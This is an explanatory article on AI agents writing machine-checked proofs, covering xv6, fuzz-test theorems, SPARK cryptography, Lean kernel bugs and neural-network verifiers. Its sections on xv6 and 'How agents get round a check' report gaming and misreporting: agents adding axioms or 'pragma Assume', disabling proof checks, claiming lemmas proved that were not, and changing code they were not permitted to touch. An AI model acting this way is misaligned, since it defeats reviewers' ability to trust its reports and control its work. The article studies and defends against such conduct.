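| What the user does | What the theorem guarantees |
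|---|---|
| Saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine, and searches the file for "a" | The output is "again", or a permitted error |
| Runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox | The program may print anything until the next restart, but the kernel stays safe and the next start behaves as specified |
| Overwrites the shell with other data | The kernel's invariants still hold, but the theorem does not say what the console will print |

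This short statement implies a great deal about the kernel, because to print `hello world` the system has to find the right program on disk, set up its memory, switch between processes and handle interrupts, whatever the other cores are doing. The theorem rules out any bug in these steps that could produce the wrong output. Readers can judge the statement without reading the 1.6 million lines that support it.

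The theorem is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that it is easy to see xv6 respond by running it in a simulator, but they have not proved liveness. Unlike the seL4 team, they also have not proved noninterference, so one process might be able to learn another's secrets.

The theorem is also limited by its memory model, which lets each core delay its own writes and reorder its reads but requires all cores to see writes in a single order. RISC-V's standard rules are looser, so the theorem doesn't cover every RISC-V processor. The theorem also applies to only one binary. Compiling xv6 with a different version of GCC could produce different instructions, which would need their own proof.

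### Reasoning about eight cores at once

The model has eight cores, and their steps can interleave in too many ways to consider one by one. IronFleet handled this by reordering events so that each host's step ran without interruption. That works when hosts only exchange messages, but xv6's cores can read and write the same memory at any instruction.

MachCSL uses *concurrent separation logic*, in which a proof about one core may use a piece of memory only while it owns that memory. Suppose several cores add one to a shared number, `count`, which a lock protects. The lock is a word in memory that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has it. The invariant is:

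```
either  lock = 0  and the lock owns count
or      lock = 1  and the core that took the lock owns count
```

1. A core writes 1 to the lock and reads the old value in a single indivisible instruction. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so the core tries again.
2. If the old value was 0, the lock owned `count`, and ownership now passes to the core.
3. The core loads `count`, adds one and stores the result. These are three separate instructions, but no other core can touch `count` in between, so the proof can treat them as ordinary sequential code.
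4. The core gives `count` back to the lock and sets the lock to 0.

Hoare's notation fits poorly here because a processor never finishes. It fetches one instruction after another, and an interrupt can divert it at almost any point. In MachCSL, a function's specification is therefore that the processor can safely run forever from the start of the function, provided that it can safely run forever from the place the function returns to. The caller's proof has to establish that condition. At the top level, the kernel and all the programs it runs form one infinite loop.

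The kernel must also be protected from unverified programs. One theorem covers every instruction a user program could execute. After each one, the processor either is still in user mode, with the kernel's memory unchanged, or has entered the kernel's handler in a known state. While proving this, the researchers found that an instruction called WRS.NTO lets a user program put its core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but they had to change their invariant to allow it.

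Much of the proof consists of tedious details. For example, the kernel keeps a table of processes whose entries are 360 bytes long, and the C code finds an entry's position by dividing the difference between two addresses by 360. Division is slow, so GCC instead shifts the difference right by three places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a constant M for which 45 × M equals 1 modulo 2⁶⁴. For the entry at position 2, the difference is 720, the shift gives 90, and 90 × M = 2 × (45 × M), which equals 2 modulo 2⁶⁴. This works only when the difference is an exact multiple of 360, so the proof has to establish that too.

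### What the people contributed

The agents wrote the proofs and helped write the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned MachCSL in detail and worked closely on the layers, abstractions and specifications that connect the hardware to the main theorem. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The proof about xv6's disk log is an example of this work. The file system groups related disk writes into transactions, each of which may change only a limited number of blocks. The first version of the proof counted every write in a transaction. This overcounted the blocks, because the kernel may write the same block several times and the log stores it only once. The second version tracked which blocks a transaction had already written.

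That version failed when a program looked up a path such as `/a/../b/../c/..` while other processes were deleting each directory on it. The lookup might have to record an unlimited number of deletions, but its transaction stays small because the process that deletes a directory has already logged the same change. The researchers told the agent to count blocks across transactions, and the agent then finished the proof.

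The agent also tried shortcuts. xv6's function `ialloc` allocates an *inode*, the record that describes a file. The function briefly holds no lock, so the proof has to show that no other process can free the inode during that time. The agent could not prove this. On one attempt it changed xv6 so that the function no longer released the disk block at that point, and on another it added an axiom. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and they caught the axiom because their automatic build listed every axiom the main theorem depended on.

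The agent had been trying to prove something false, because a bug in another function, `iput`, made `ialloc` unsafe. After the researchers fixed the bug, the agent completed the proof, although the argument was still difficult.

This was one of 11 bugs that the project found in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. The project found another when the agent could not prove that a lookup always returned the file the caller meant. The kernel would follow the `..` entry of a directory that another process had deleted, and would also create new files in the deleted directory.

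The project also found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that converts the model to Lean. Finding a bug in the hardware model is encouraging, because a proof assistant doesn't check whether the model is correct. But if an error in the model makes a proof easier, nothing in the proving process will flag it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

xv6 is one program with a detailed theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which the company and the verification firm Theorem proved a simple property of many programs. They used 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

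Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test is a small function, or entry point, that passes whatever bytes it receives to the library. A tool calls it with millions of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications:

```
fuzz test:   run the entry point on many generated inputs
             and report any crash
theorem:     for every input under 64 MB,
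             the entry point exits normally
```

Reusing the tests removed the usual need to write a specification, because the libraries' developers had already chosen which functions to test and what counted as a failure. Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally, which, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own assertions. As with xv6, the proofs are in Rocq and apply to compiled RISC-V code.

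Where a library had a bug, the proof could not succeed. Claude then repaired the code and proved the new version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs and lists these examples:

- A counter in a decompression routine could drop below zero, which could make the program write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory available.
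- One library read outside its permitted memory if a program used file descriptors in a particular order.
- libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A mistake in a program's logic let users get round a limit on file downloads.

Testing had missed some of these bugs for years. To find the one in the image decoder, a fuzzing tool would have had to generate a very large file with the right contents, but fuzzing tools mostly try small inputs because large ones are slow.

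The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs with all library code built into one file, running in a simplified model of Linux. They do not cover inputs of 64 MB or more, or functions that the fuzz tests do not reach. They also fall far short of functional correctness, because a program can avoid crashing and still produce the wrong output, as an image decoder would if it returned a blank picture for every file.

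*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average about 750,000 lines per entry point. That is more than four times the length of seL4's correctness proof, for a much weaker property. Proofs about individual instructions are long, and agents have little reason to be concise. The length does not make the theorems less certain, but writing and checking the proofs costs money. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and proof reuse to reduce the cost considerably, which suggests that it is still substantial.

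The two projects are less independent than they look, because both used Claude, Rocq and RISC-V, and Zeldovich was an author of both. They are strong evidence that agents can write very long proofs, but weaker evidence that an ordinary software team could get similar results.

### From single lemmas to whole projects

AI provers do very well on isolated problems. Logical Intelligence, a startup, reports that its prover Aleph solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of university mathematics competition problems. Such a score is weak evidence that a prover could verify a whole program.

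A benchmark problem comes with a statement to prove, and the statement is usually true. In a new verification project, somebody has to come up with most of the statements, including the invariants. A lemma may be impossible to prove because the invariant it relies on is too weak. Some lemmas are false because the program has a bug, as with `ialloc`.

A project also needs all its lemmas proved. If a prover had a 99% chance of proving each one independently, it would complete a 500-lemma project less than 1% of the time. Trying again helps if the prover was unlucky, but if the lemma is false, the fix may be to change a definition that hundreds of finished proofs depend on.

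Long projects are also hard to coordinate. Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem* describes this problem in pure mathematics, where the statements are much clearer than in software. Agents made some early progress on a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those early attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of the dependencies between theorems. The agents used this graph to choose what to prove next.

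People can do this coordination instead. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a researcher at the verification company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently but needed him as a "project manager". Kaashoek and Zeldovich's prompts seem to have served much the same purpose on a larger scale. A buyer comparing AI provers should therefore ask for a result on a complete program and find out who wrote the specification and the main invariants.

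### Proof compared with code review

An agent can also look for bugs by reading the code, forming a theory about what might go wrong and testing it. This method, called *agentic code review*, needs no specification or proof assistant. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment that compared it with three other methods.

Anthropic collected 21 known *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Nine were in the SQLite database, eight in an image library, and four in two compression programs. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unrepaired code and had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per attempt. It succeeded if one of its inputs gave different results on the unrepaired and repaired versions.

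In half of the trials, Anthropic also told the model which invariant the code should preserve.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to explore possible inputs | 0 | 2 |

For symbolic execution with the invariant, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

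With only 21 bugs, the difference between code review and proof is too small to mean much. Knowing the invariant had a much larger effect, nearly doubling the number of bugs that code review found and more than doubling the number that proofs found. A written specification is therefore useful even to a team that doesn't plan to prove anything.

The proofs in this experiment were informal arguments that no proof assistant checked, so the results don't show how many of the bugs a Rocq or Lean proof would have found. In principle, completing a proof against the right specification would expose all of them, but a proof that a program never crashes would miss any bug that produces a wrong answer without crashing.

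Anthropic also gave the code-review task, without the invariants, to other models. Some recent models had probably seen the older bugs in training, since they could describe them without looking at the code. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model, so they give a fairer comparison:

| Model | Found out of 21 | Found out of the 9 unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
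| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

Code review is improving quickly, and it works on software that is far too large to verify. During the experiment it also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the same projects, and the maintainers did not appear to know about 127 of them. In separate tests, it found a flaw in the firmware of Caliptra, a security component built into chips. The flaw could let the chip run unverified firmware.

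People still have to check what a reviewer reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the backlog in Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's models. By November, Anthropic's public record listed 5,276 confirmed vulnerabilities, excluding duplicates, and fixes for 217 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

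A failed proof creates this kind of work, because somebody has to find out whether the code, the specification or the agent is at fault, but the checker has already examined every step of a completed proof. A proof can also begin before there is any code to review. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes modelling a rule for the Monad blockchain that should ensure users can pay their fees. The company found an error in the rule within a few weeks, while the design was still only a document.

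Code review is the better choice for finding bugs cheaply across a large body of software, but it can't show that none remain. For a small component that attackers are certain to target, a team could use review to remove the obvious bugs and then attempt a proof.

### Which costs have fallen

The effort of writing proof text has fallen most. The agents that wrote xv6's proof produced nearly 16,000 lines a day, about as many as a seL4 expert wrote in a year. These line counts should be compared with care, because xv6's proof has about 240 lines for each line of code and seL4's has 19. But the agents also saved people a lot of time. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich had done nothing else for 102 days, they would have spent about 0.6 person-years, while seL4's functional correctness proof took 20.5, including its tools.

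At that rate, the 5,000-line component from the previous section would need less than half a person-year, or roughly $60,000 in salaries at seL4's prices, compared with the earlier estimates of $635,000 to $1.81 million. The $60,000 excludes the cost of running the agents and holds only if the company can hire people as experienced as these two professors. It would be unwise to budget for that amount before trying the method on part of the component.

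Updating proofs may also take less work now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, and Claude proved repaired versions of the libraries in which it had found bugs. An agent saved Ochem several days of work on his old SPARK proof. The seL4 team has kept its own proofs up to date through years of new features, but none of these projects has yet done so with an agent-written proof.

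AI agents have not much reduced the work of deciding what to prove. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write formal specifications before an AI system can prove that a program meets them, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. The fuzz tests avoided most of this work only because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. For xv6, two experts wrote instructions three times as long as a research paper, and they also had to notice when the agent changed the problem instead of solving it.

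## Reviewing proofs that no one has read

Nobody is likely to read all 1.6 million lines of the proof about xv6, and nobody needs to as long as someone reviews the theorem, the model of the machine and the proof checker. But an agent may now have written the theorem and the model as well as the proof, and agents have become good at finding faults in checkers.

### A theorem that left out the order of two fields

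*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK. The collection has 77,700 lines, of which a person wrote 1,800, and includes cryptographic algorithms, TLS 1.3, SSH and a messaging program. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, derived 49,280 logical conditions, called *proof obligations*, from the code and proved them all. A human supervisor gave the agents general directions but wrote none of their code or proofs.

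Most of these obligations establish less than functional correctness. The agents proved that the hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange algorithm X25519 compute correct results. For the post-quantum algorithms and the protocols, they proved little more than the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds array reads.

Philipp estimates that the work took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one algorithm, FrodoKEM. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision. That ratio of 40 falls to about 20 when review and preparing the agents' instructions are included. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer might have been much faster, and the ratio may not hold for functional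 correctness because the proof covered only run-time errors.

The SSH program shows what such a proof can miss. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives each of its keys from four values:

```
standard:  key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:     key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is a secret that both sides share, H is a digest of the handshake, X is a letter that makes each key different, and `session_id` identifies the connection. The agent swapped H and X. Every obligation still passed, because none specified the order. The handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, also seemed to work, since the key exchange and the server's signature don't use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed to decrypt correctly. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without trouble, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

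A proof could have caught this only if the specification had included the formula with the fields in the right order. If the agent had misread the standard while writing the specification, it could have proved the wrong formula correct. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their documents, so that nobody has to translate the documents.

FrodoKEM had a similar fault. Its encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The official test vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake. The proof covered only run-time errors, so the encoding had no formal specification, although Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

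### How agents get round a check

When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations for the algorithm ML-KEM, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells GNATprove to accept a fact without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. The agent stopped doing this after its instructions forbade it, but then began to mark code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes the code from proof.

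Philipp could not ban that setting, because code that opens network connections or gets random numbers from the operating system needs it. The rule still depends on written instructions and human review. A build could enforce it more reliably by comparing the excluded code with a list that a person has approved, and stopping if the two differ.

Philipp concludes that an agent will weaken the question if that is easier than improving the code. The agents that simplified Axon's optimisations and added an axiom to the xv6 proof fit this pattern. An agent's report of success is therefore poor evidence, and a reviewer needs a check that the agent cannot change.

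### Reviewing specifications that agents wrote

According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification and now run Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications too. If one agent writes both the specification and the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will succeed despite it.

*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude Code produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. That leaves about one problem in 80 without such a specification, and a proof checker cannot identify which ones.

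The usual reply is that people can check a specification more easily than code. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) contrasts reading 5,000 lines of agent-written code with reading a 25-line specification, and proposes that engineers stop reading verified code entirely. He estimates that this would cut the human attention spent on review by more than 90%. The proposal is largely untested, and he has not yet run his planned experiment on how well people understand such specifications. Asking an agent to specify and verify its own code also costs more than asking for the code alone, up to 2.9 times as much in a test on five Rust components.

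Hickey is right that 25 lines are easier to read, but readers may not notice what those lines omit. IronRSL's specification was 85 lines, and it still allowed the system to run the same request twice. A reviewer of the SSH program would have had to compare the specification with the standard to notice that the specification did not cover key derivation. This is manageable for one protocol, but someone has to do it for every component.

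*lf-lean*, from the firm Theorem, proposes that for tasks such as translation, people check one program that generates all the specifications instead of checking each specification. In Anthropic's proofs about fuzz tests, one statement similarly covered 239 entry points. This approach saves the most effort when many tasks have the same goal, but it makes a mistake in the generator more serious.

AI-written specifications are less risky when people use them only to find bugs. An error in a specification used for testing may cause a false alarm, which someone will investigate, whereas a proof gives no warning if its specification is wrong in the same way as the code. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs in a Production Hypervisor* (2026) reports that an agent wrote executable specifications for pKVM, Android's hypervisor, and found four substantial bugs.

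### A model with the programmer's mistakes in it

A short theorem can also depend on a long description of the machine. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine whose central theorem, only a few lines long, states that the engine's RISC-V and x86-64 executables never crash on any input. But "crash" is defined only within a model of a Linux process, and the files for the RISC-V version of that model run to about 7,700 lines.

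SafeJIT contains a *just-in-time compiler*, which translates a JavaScript program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often target such compilers because a wrong assumption about a value's type can corrupt memory. The proof has to cover all machine code the compiler could generate for any JavaScript program.

AI agents wrote the engine, the model and the proof in four weeks, producing 485,000 lines of Lean covering 6,500 lines of C. Ebner, a researcher at Microsoft, sent about 180 prompts, 68 of which were variations on "please continue". His most important intervention came on the fifth day, when he noticed that the agent was not using separation logic. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof.

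In the model, a crash is a state from which the process cannot take another step. If the model allows a step where a real process would crash, the proof can succeed for a faulty program. This happened twice:

- **Stale instructions.** A processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache. After a program writes new machine code, it must ask Linux to clear the old copies. SafeJIT made this request but ignored the answer, so if the request failed, the processor might run old instructions. The first model had no instruction cache, so it could not represent the problem.
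- **Large addresses.** SafeJIT stores each memory address in 48 bits. The first model assumed that Linux would only use addresses below 2³⁸, but on some RISC-V machines it can use addresses up to 2⁵⁶. SafeJIT would shorten the address 2⁴⁸ + 4,096 to 4,096 and then access the wrong memory.

Testing and the proof had both missed the two bugs. Ebner found them by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, which took the agent only minutes. Once the agents corrected the process model, the existing proofs failed at the code that needed repair. For the cache, the new model marks every byte the program writes and does not allow a marked byte to run. Only a successful request to clear the cache removes the marks.

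Ebner attributes this to the agent making the same optimistic assumptions in the model as in the code. People do this too, but in human projects a second person often writes or reviews the model. Ebner recommends routine review by a different agent. For each feature the model leaves out, the reviewer should ask whether the omission makes the program's task harder or easier. A model in which every system call may fail is safe in this respect, because a program that handles every failure will also work on a machine where failures are rare.

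Outsiders cannot yet check these results because the proofs are not public, and an AI agent wrote Ebner's paper from the project's records. The two bugs are still a credible warning because they reflect poorly on the project's own method.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. No one has proved or disproved it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

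The proof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. When a data type refers to itself inside another type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle it. If the other type had a parameter that none of its data used, the kernel dropped the parameter from the auxiliary type without checking it. Someone could therefore use a meaningless expression as the parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, so the proof worked only if its definition went directly to the kernel.

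nanoda did check that parameter, but the July version Kumar used had a different fault. It did not verify the type named in an expression that extracts one field from a structure. The disproof put an expression of this kind in the place that Lean never inspected, so each checker missed it for its own reason. nanoda's developers had fixed their fault about a week before Lean's became known. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

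On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Lean (2026) warns in its release notes that the fault had also affected comparator, the tool it recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Lean's September release fixed three more faults, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Lean4lean, in the table below, is a version of the kernel written in Lean itself.

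| Fault in Lean's official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Did not have it, but had the separate fault | Affected |
| The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected both known false proofs | Not reported |
| A missing check let a proof extract data it should not have | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| A 32-bit counter for memory use could overflow | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime system |

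All these faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a team that writes its own proofs in the ordinary way. They matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted source, and an agent trying to pass the check may be one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that researchers have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

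A second checker helps even though two checkers accepted the Collatz disproof, because that proof could pass both only by exploiting a separate fault in each. The checker Nanoda rejected some of the later false proofs, and when checkers disagree, developers know where to look for a fault. The Lean project therefore encourages people to write their own kernels and submit them to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site.

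The benefit depends on whether the kernels are independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as a direct adaptation of the official kernel that probably shares some of its bugs. Another kernel, nanobruijn, began as a copy of nanoda. Kiota's developers wrote their kernel from scratch, and it checked Lean's main mathematics library in about 37 minutes. These five kernels therefore have three separate origins.

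Developers can also verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) proves parts of Lean's kernel correct, and the work uncovered one bug that could have allowed false proofs. This work did not prevent the July fault, because lean4lean had copied the official kernel's treatment of the affected types.

### Checks to run before accepting a proof

A reviewer can run most of these checks without reading the proof:

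1. **Protect the statement.** Keep the theorem, the definitions it uses and the machine model where the agent cannot change them. Compare them with the approved versions after every session.
2. **List everything accepted without proof.** In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem and reveals any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Ebner's agent once reported a lemma as proved while it still contained one. In SPARK, search for `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`.
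3. **Show that the assumptions can be true together.** If a theorem requires an array to be both empty and non-empty, every program satisfies it. Hickey proposes requiring a proved example of an input that meets the conditions. Ebner has done this for the starting values of SafeJIT's registers, but not for its whole starting state.
4. **Break the code on purpose.** Swap two fields or remove a test, then see whether the proof still succeeds, much as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. This would have exposed the gap in the SSH proof.
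5. **Use tests that the agent did not write.** Official test vectors and connections to independent programs are best, because an agent can make the same mistake in its code and its tests.
6. **Ask someone else to attack the model.** Use a person or an agent based on a different AI model, and ask which failures of the real machine the model leaves out.
7. **Check the finished proof again.** Rebuild it from the source on a clean machine, then run current versions of at least two kernels with separate origins.

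## Verifying a trained neural network

A trained neural network is also a program, and its basic operations are simple. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function. But training set the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fitted a set of examples, so there are no design reasons behind them for a proof to follow. Functional correctness usually can't be proved either, because it is too hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a cat.

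### The robustness property

Researchers therefore take an input whose correct label they know and ask whether the network's answer can change nearby. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if:

```
for every input x' in which each number differs from x by at most δ:
    the network gives x' the same label as x
```

A colour image 32 pixels square contains 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images (a number with 1,466 digits), too many to test one by one.

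This *robustness property* became the standard specification partly because it is easy to write. A test set of 10,000 labelled images gives 10,000 specifications, one for each image. The property also targets a known weakness, since an attacker can often make a network misclassify an image by changing it imperceptibly, and it confines the proof to a small region around one input. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares two copies of a network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

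Robustness doesn't require the label to be right, and it doesn't cover inputs further away, so a robust network is not necessarily safe.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Some networks have more meaningful specifications, such as those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of the best advice for each situation, but it needed more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together the networks need less than 3 MB.

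Each network receives five numbers, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these couldn't rule out bad advice in situations that weren't simulated.

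Each network has 300 units that apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs z. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to linear formulas, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method handles well. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily lets their values be inconsistent. As it searches for an input that violates the property, it repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same unit five times. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds on the others often determined their states too.

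| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 for those proved |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 |
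| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

Three further properties, each of a single network, took between 6 and 50 hours to prove.

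In the last row of the table, the network's advice differed from the original table of advice, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

Reluplex also checked robustness at five inputs to one of the networks. At one of them, proving robustness took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

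No known method avoids such growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is *NP-complete*, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes this for each clause:

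```
y = 1 - ReLU(1 - (p + q + r))
```

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is true, and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses can add up to n only if a single choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many trained networks are easier to verify.

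### Bounding the output of a tiny network

Most newer tools compute bounds on a network's output and tighten them until they settle the question. A network with two units shows how:

```
a = x1 + x2
b = x1 - x2
output = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)        x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1
```

1. **Intervals.** Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2 and the output is at most 4. This bound is loose because a reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and b reaches 2 only when x2 is −1.
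2. **Linear relaxation.** Between −2 and 2, the curve of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. The output is therefore at most (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1). Since a + b = 2 × x1, this equals x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The bound improves because x2 cancels out, whereas intervals discard the connection between a and b.
3. **Splitting.** If both units are active, the output is a + b = 2 × x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the output is a or b alone, again at most 2. If neither is active, it is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2.

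| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The output is at most 4 | Intervals |
| The output is at most 3 | Linear relaxation |
| The output is at most 2.5 | Splitting |
| The output is at most 1.5 | A counterexample: x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give 2 |

When the relaxation's bound is higher than the claimed limit, the claim may still be true. Here the bound is 3 and the limit is 2.5, so the tool has to split the problem or look for a counterexample.

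A tool that uses *branch and bound* doesn't always have to consider every combination. To prove that the output is at most 2.5, it can first split on a. If a is inactive, the output is ReLU(b), which intervals already limit to 2, so that case needs no further work. If a is active, the relaxation still gives an upper bound of 3, so the tool splits on b and finds a maximum of 2 in each half. This takes three cases instead of four.

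To prove robustness, the tool bounds the difference between the correct label's score and every other label's score. If all the differences stay positive throughout the region, the label can't change.

### Why undecided units determine the cost

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development is led from the University of Illinois, applies the same ideas to networks with millions of weights. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how it works. It carries linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. Each undecided unit needs a line below its curve as well as one above, and several slopes are valid for the lower line. The tool adjusts these slopes to get the tightest final bound, which is the α in its name. The β refers to a way of including the assumptions made by each split in the bounds.

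*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a later addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the region. The tool's developers report that it more than halved the running time for proofs about the stability of neural controllers.

How long such a proof takes depends less on the number of weights than on the number of undecided units, whose input ranges include values both above and below zero. Each may have to be split into two cases, so k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. A larger δ widens the ranges and leaves more units undecided, and loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in the next. The competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

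When a network has only a few inputs, a tool can instead divide the input region, which narrows the ranges in every layer at once. This helps with the five inputs of ACAS Xu but much less with the thousands of inputs in an image.

### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

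α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In the 2026 competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List came third. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code. An AI agent can evidently write a competitive verifier. But the competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program could check, so anyone who relies on a result has to trust the verifier's code.

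The 2025 results for α,β-CROWN show where the difficulty lies:

| Task | Parameters (mainly weights) | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
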